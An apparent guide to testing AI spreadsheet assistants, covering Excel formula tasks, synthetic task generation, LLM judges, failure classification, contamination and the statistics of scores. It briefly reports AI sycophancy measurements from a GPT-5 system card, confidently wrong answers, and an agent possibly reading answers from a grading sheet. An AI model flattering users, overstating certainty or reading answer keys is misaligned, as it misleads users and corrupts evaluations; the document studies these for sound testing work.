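`=SUMPRODUCT(($B$2:$B$2000=$F2)*(--$A$2:$A$2000=G$1)*$C$2:$C$2000)`

The two minus signs convert months stored as text into numbers. If a month or an amount contains text that isn't a number, such as "n/a", the formula returns #VALUE!, an error the user can at least see.

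An assistant in a chat window can't see that some amounts in the file are stored as text, so failing it for overlooking them would be unfair. For these two variants, the request should mention that some numbers were imported and may be stored as text, or the assistant should receive the file. A reply that points out the text amounts and explains how to convert them is arguably better than the long formula, and the scoring rule should accept it.

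### Can a model write the tasks?

Making variants by hand is slow. In August 2025, Singha and colleagues at Microsoft described a way to expand a few forum cases into a large set of broken formulas for assistants to repair.

The researchers started with posts on MrExcel that contained a table, a broken formula and an accepted answer. They ran both formulas in Calc.ts, a program that calculates Excel formulas outside Excel, to confirm that the broken one gave an error and the accepted one didn't. Only a third of the remaining examples passed the first review by hand. In one that failed, the table included a column with the expected results, which would have given away the answer. Groups of at least three reviewers then corrected or dropped the faulty examples, which left 59.

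GPT-4o received these seeds one at a time and wrote 25 new examples from each. Calc.ts accepted 1,095 of the results, and a language model acting as judge approved 618 of those, at about two cents per approved example. The seeds were essential because, without one, GPT-4o mostly produced trivial cases, such as a formula that divides by zero.

The set is large and cheap, but it doesn't resemble the forum cases. The judge approved 85% of the examples with #DIV/0! errors and only 27% of those with #VALUE! errors. As a result, #DIV/0! accounts for 39% of the set, although it seems to have been rare among the seeds. The new examples were also easier. GPT-4.1 succeeded on them about twice as often as on the forum cases, so anyone who saw only the higher rate would expect far too much of the model.

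The judge was only moderately reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people agreed with each other at 0.60 on 24 sampled examples, and the judge agreed with each of them at 0.42. (The paper's closing discussion gives 0.25 instead.) In one case the judge approved a price column that contained the word "Three", which both people considered unrealistic. A model is probably more useful for varying the numbers and layout of a real case, where a trusted formula can calculate the new answers.

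### Run every model several times in the product people use

The same model can do better or worse in a different product, so testers should use the chat window, add-in or agent they want to assess, with the settings its users normally have. Each attempt needs a new chat with any memory feature turned off, or the assistant may reuse an earlier answer. Alternating between assistants on the same days also helps, so that a temporary server problem at one company doesn't affect all of its results.

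The tester has to paste the formula exactly as the assistant wrote it. If the tester fixes even an obvious slip, such as a semicolon where a comma should be, the score partly reflects the tester's skill.

If four assistants attempt 100 tasks five times each, somebody has to collect 2,000 replies, which takes about 67 hours at two minutes per reply. With three attempts per task, it takes 40 hours.

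### Recalculate in Excel

The results should come from Excel itself, because a file can look right in LibreOffice and still fail when the user opens it. For the sales grid, the tester pastes the formula into G2 of each of the five workbooks, copies it across and down, and presses Ctrl+Alt+F9 to recalculate everything. If a separate sheet called Answers holds the right totals in the same cells, this formula counts the wrong ones:

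`=SUMPRODUCT(--(ABS(G2:H3-Answers!G2:H3)>0.005))`

It should show 0, and an error anywhere in the grid makes it show an error too. The tester must add the Answers sheet after the assistant has finished, or an agent could read the totals from it. For the workbook that includes West, the ranges have to extend to row 4. The attempt passes only if all five workbooks are right.

### Classify the errors

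A score doesn't show users what to watch for, so the testers should also record the symptom and cause of each failure separately. In a spreadsheet, a #NAME? error can come from an invented function, an old version of Excel or a missing prefix in the file, and each needs a different remedy. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorts user-reported problems with open models into 33 kinds of symptom and 27 kinds of cause.

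Researchers usually derive the categories from the failures. For *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), three people read 100 failures and described each in their own words. They merged the descriptions into categories, added rules for borderline cases, and finalized the list before they and a colleague applied it to 384 failures. Finalizing the list first makes it possible to measure how often the readers agree. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) treats the fact that 150 cases produced no categories beyond its refined list as a sign that the list was complete. Two people can usually read all the failures from a test of 100 formula tasks.

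Potts and Sudhof needed a method that language models could apply to 100,000 conversations. They first read conversations themselves and settled on eight types of invisible failure. In "the confidence trap", the assistant states something wrong with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In "the silent mismatch", the assistant answers a different question from the one the user meant, for example by writing a formula that averages individual sales when the user wanted average monthly sales.

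Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then labelled 1,000 conversations for practice, compared their labels and refined the instructions. In the final version, models first marked each message with signals from a list of 63, such as "user expresses frustration". The labelling model then chose the types of failure using only a summary of those signals. Only ten conversations were put in the category for unexplained failures.

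The two models agreed on whether and how a conversation had failed in 86% of cases when they read the conversation and 94% when they read the summary. But both read the same summary, which already combined their earlier judgments, so they had less to disagree about. Higher agreement doesn't mean the labels were right, and the paper doesn't report how often people would have chosen the same labels.

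In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a model compare each wrong answer with a correct one and name the first major error, because later errors often follow from it. They grouped the names from about 7,000 failures into 17 categories. One of the most common was leaving out something the question had asked for, which they think researchers have neglected. Naming the first major error suits spreadsheets well, because one wrong row can make every total below it wrong.

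### Keep some tasks secret and rerun the test after each update

To avoid contamination, testers should publish only a few of the tasks. Forum questions are already public, so Ma and colleagues reworded them, changed the data and moved the tables to different cells. These changes make a memorised answer less useful, but they don't help if a model has memorised the method.

A model that does much better on the public tasks than on the secret ones may have seen the public ones before. But with 70 public tasks and 30 secret ones, a model that gets 90% right could easily show a gap of up to about 13 points by chance.

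*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the instructions or the underlying documents change. The new replies can be worded differently from the old ones, as long as they break none of the rules. Companies don't always announce changes to a chat product, so it is sensible to run the set monthly as well. New cases should go into a separate batch, because adding them to the old set would make this month's score impossible to compare with last month's.

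### Do tests built from failures overstate failure?

A test built only from failures will make assistants look worse than they are in daily use. *GDP.xlsx* has this problem because it started from work that AI models had got wrong. Including successes, and weighting each task by how many ordinary requests it represents, would correct this.

Suppose a team saves 1,000 requests, of which its assistant got 940 right and 60 wrong. The team builds a test from all 60 failures and a random 60 of the successes, so each success in the test represents nearly 16 of the original successes. The team then runs the test on an updated model.

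| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 60 former failures | 0 | 40 |
| Right on the 60 former successes | 60 | 57 |
| Plain score | 50% | 81% |
| Weighted score | 94% | 93% |

When the results are weighted, the new model is no better than the old one, because the three successes it lost represent 47 requests and the failures it fixed represent only 40. It would look like a huge improvement if the test included only the failures.

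The weighted score is fairer but less precise. Three errors in 60 are consistent with a true error rate from 1% to 14%, so the new model's success rate in daily use could be between 85% and 97%. Adding more of the successes to the test would narrow that range. The old model should also attempt all 120 tasks again, since some of its 60 failures were surely bad luck.

Building a test from reported failures can distort the ranking of assistants as well as their scores. Suppose two assistants each fail on 10% of requests, independently, and every test case comes from a complaint about the first. The first will score close to zero and the second about 90%. The reports should therefore come from users of every assistant in the comparison.

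A deliberately hard test is still useful for measuring improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery fell by 64% between GPT-4o and the main GPT-5 model. In a random sample of real replies, sycophancy became 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. The hard test gave a good idea of the decline, but only the random sample could show how common sycophancy was.

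OpenAI has since tried to estimate such rates before a release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company takes real conversations, has the new model rewrite the next reply, and counts the problems. After the release, it checks the estimate against actual use. A team with 1,000 saved requests could do the same with a random 100 of them.

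### How many tasks are enough?

An assistant that gets 60 out of 60 tasks right could still have a failure rate of about 5%. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, using the same 5% threshold, is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 successes in a row.

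With a 5% failure rate, a workbook with 25 separate formulas has a 72% chance of at least one mistake. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual standard error formula gives zero when there are no failures, which can make a perfect score look far more certain than it is.

The 60 trials also have to be independent. Sixty attempts at the sales grid would measure how reliable the assistant is at that task, but not at lookups or dates. Twelve tasks with five versions of the data each aren't 60 independent trials either, because an assistant that misunderstands SUMIFS will probably fail all five versions of a task that needs it.

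Repeating a task reduces only the random variation in results on that task, so it can't make up for having too few tasks. In the 20-task simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, unlimited further attempts at each task would have lowered the standard error only from 7.3 points to 7.1. The table shows three ways to divide 300 attempts among tasks if, as in that simulation, the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

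| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 15 | 6.9 points |

One attempt at each of 300 tasks gives the most precise average, but it can't show whether an assistant gets the same task right every time. Three attempts at each of 100 tasks are a reasonable compromise for most teams, though more attempts can't make up for poorly chosen tasks.

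### Compare two assistants on the same tasks

Suppose two assistants both solve 70 tasks out of 100 and both fail 14. The first alone solves another 12, and the second alone solves the last four. Their scores are 82% and 74%. Only the 16 tasks on which they differ help to decide which is better. If the two were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

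p = 2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.08,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 heads in 16 tosses. By the usual 5% standard, an eight-point lead on 100 tasks is therefore not quite enough to call the first assistant better, though it is hardly evidence that they are equal.

Comparing the two assistants task by task is still much more informative than comparing their totals. A test using only the totals, 82 and 74, would give a p of about 0.17. The result is also sensitive to single tasks. If one of the second assistant's four tasks had gone to the first instead, the split would be 13 to 3 and p would drop to 0.02. With 200 tasks and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8 and p would be 0.007.

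If each assistant attempts every task three times, each task should still count only once, for example as solved if all three attempts were right. The testers should choose that rule before they see the results. They should also be careful when comparing many products, because ten assistants make 45 pairs, and about two of those comparisons would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if all ten assistants were equally good.
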